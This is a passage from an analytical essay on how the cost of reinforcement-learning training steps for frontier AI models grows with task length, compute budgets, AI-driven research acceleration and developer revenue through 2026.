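OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With g = 3 and d = 1.5, the right-hand side is 4.5. In the middle case h^a is 4.7, so a training step would take almost the same share of the budget from year to year, even though its cost would more than triple each year. In the unfavourable case its share would rise 3.3-fold a year.

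Estimates of computing capacity give a similar answer. OpenAI's capacity grew roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That growth already includes better chips, so here d excludes chip gains to avoid counting them twice. Without them, d is about 1.3 in the central estimate, and 1.3 × 4 gives 5.2.

Spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than total training spending for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Some of the recent growth came this way. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) points out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The improvement between them therefore came mainly from later training. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more computing for it than for pre-training the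 base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026). Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, says most of its work is now for reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Spending on reinforcement learning can grow faster than the total training budget only until it takes up the whole budget. If it starts at 10% of a budget that grows fourfold a year, and itself grows tenfold a year, it will reach that limit after two and a half years. The limit comes sooner when measured in dollars than in operations, because generation uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

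The total budget cannot keep growing at its present rate either. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, measured by computing power, and their share was rising. If they have 20% and their capacity grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. For their capacity to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

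The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the leading developers' capacity eventually grows at that rate, h^a could be at most about 3.3 without raising a training step's share. In the middle case, the share would then rise by more than 40% a year.

### The predicted slowdown in task length

Ord argues that reinforcement learning becomes expensive to scale up once it takes a large share of computing. If so, the time horizon could grow more slowly. Early in 2026, some forecasters expected its doubling time to lengthen from about three and a half months back to seven by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

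If a slowdown cut h from 10 to 3.3, with a = 0.8 and d = 1.5, the cost of a step would rise 1.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

Growth in the horizon shows no clear sign of slowing in 2026. If the doubling time had lengthened steadily from three and a half months in January to seven in December, the longest horizon would have risen over the year from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 32 hours. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached about 40 hours, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. But the difference between 32 and 40 hours is well within measurement error, so the figures do not rule out a gradual slowdown that has already begun. They are stronger evidence against an abrupt return to the old rate, which would have given about 18 hours.

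Evidence from inside Anthropic also counts against a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential data about the company's training. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers general ability rather than task length. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research.

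Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. Results from public models alone are weaker evidence, because they also fit one large jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the underlying pace, as Mowshowitz acknowledges.

If the finding is right, better methods have made up for some of the limits on computing. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall rate of progress. Progress depends on both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive.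 Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, but considers the figure very uncertain.

The acceleration affects both sides of the flat-cost condition, because it lengthens the tasks that models can do and could also speed up the work that makes tokens cheaper. If it doubled the pace of improvement in serving, from 1.7-fold a year to 1.7², or 2.9-fold, d would rise to about 2.7 under the earlier assumptions about chips and model size. But if h is 10 and a is 0.8, the cost of a step would still rise 2.4-fold a year.

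The slowdown may come later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a doubling of progress without a computing bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the argument. It does not rule out a bottleneck at higher speeds, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some methods might also work only in larger training runs, in which case extra research labour could not replace growth in computing.

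### Whether falling prices remove the burden

Epoch AI argues that the high cost of a new ability is temporary. Its argument is about the cost of using models, but it also applies to a developer that keeps training on tasks of the same length. If training costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year, like the price of a fixed level of capability, the $480 step would cost between $5 and $19 after two years.

A developer that stays a fixed distance behind the leaders pays less for each training step, but its cost per step grows just as fast. In the middle case, the leading developer pays $1,500 for a step after one year and $4,800 after two. After two years, a follower one year behind would train on the tasks the leader used a year earlier, with a model 5 to 10 times cheaper, and pay $150 to $300 for a step. The follower's tasks also lengthen every year, so its cost rises 3.2-fold a year too.

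Events in 2026 support Epoch AI's view for users. The cost of the earlier 100-call example fell by a factor of 2.5 between June and November on Anthropic's Fable models, and cheaper models could do much of the same work. Developers training their newest models benefited less, partly because chip rents rose. Epoch AI attributes that rise mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether longer tasks are worth the extra cost

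Rising training costs may not matter if the resulting models earn more. At a constant wage, a task that takes a person seven times as long is worth seven times as much. In the middle case, the cost of a step rises only 3.2-fold in the time it takes task length to grow sevenfold. The value of a task grows at least as fast as the cost of a step in every row of the first table. This would not hold for an agent that keeps its whole transcript, because with k = 1.8 the middle case's cost would rise 11-fold a year.

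However, a constant wage is a generous assumption. Customers may have far fewer week-long tasks to delegate than one-hour tasks, and a week of work takes longer to check than an hour of work. OpenAI's internal results also give reason to doubt that customers would pay for 40 hours of labour from an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

A large developer could afford even the unfavourable case. After two years, a step of 128 episodes would cost $96,000 and a run of 1,000 steps $96 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the run would cost about 0.6% of that. Experiments and larger batches could multiply the cost many times before it became a serious constraint. A small team with $10,000 could afford 13 of these episodes.

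So far, Anthropic's revenue has stayed ahead of its spending on computing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, a little over two dollars for each dollar spent. Revenue grew another 45% in the third quarter. These totals combine training with serving customers, so we can't tell from them whether training on longer tasks pays for itself.

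They also depend on continued growth. Anthropic has committed to spending $542–567 billion on computing and infrastructure, under contracts that last up to 20 years. At its second-quarter rate of spending, the company would need at least 24 years to spend that much.
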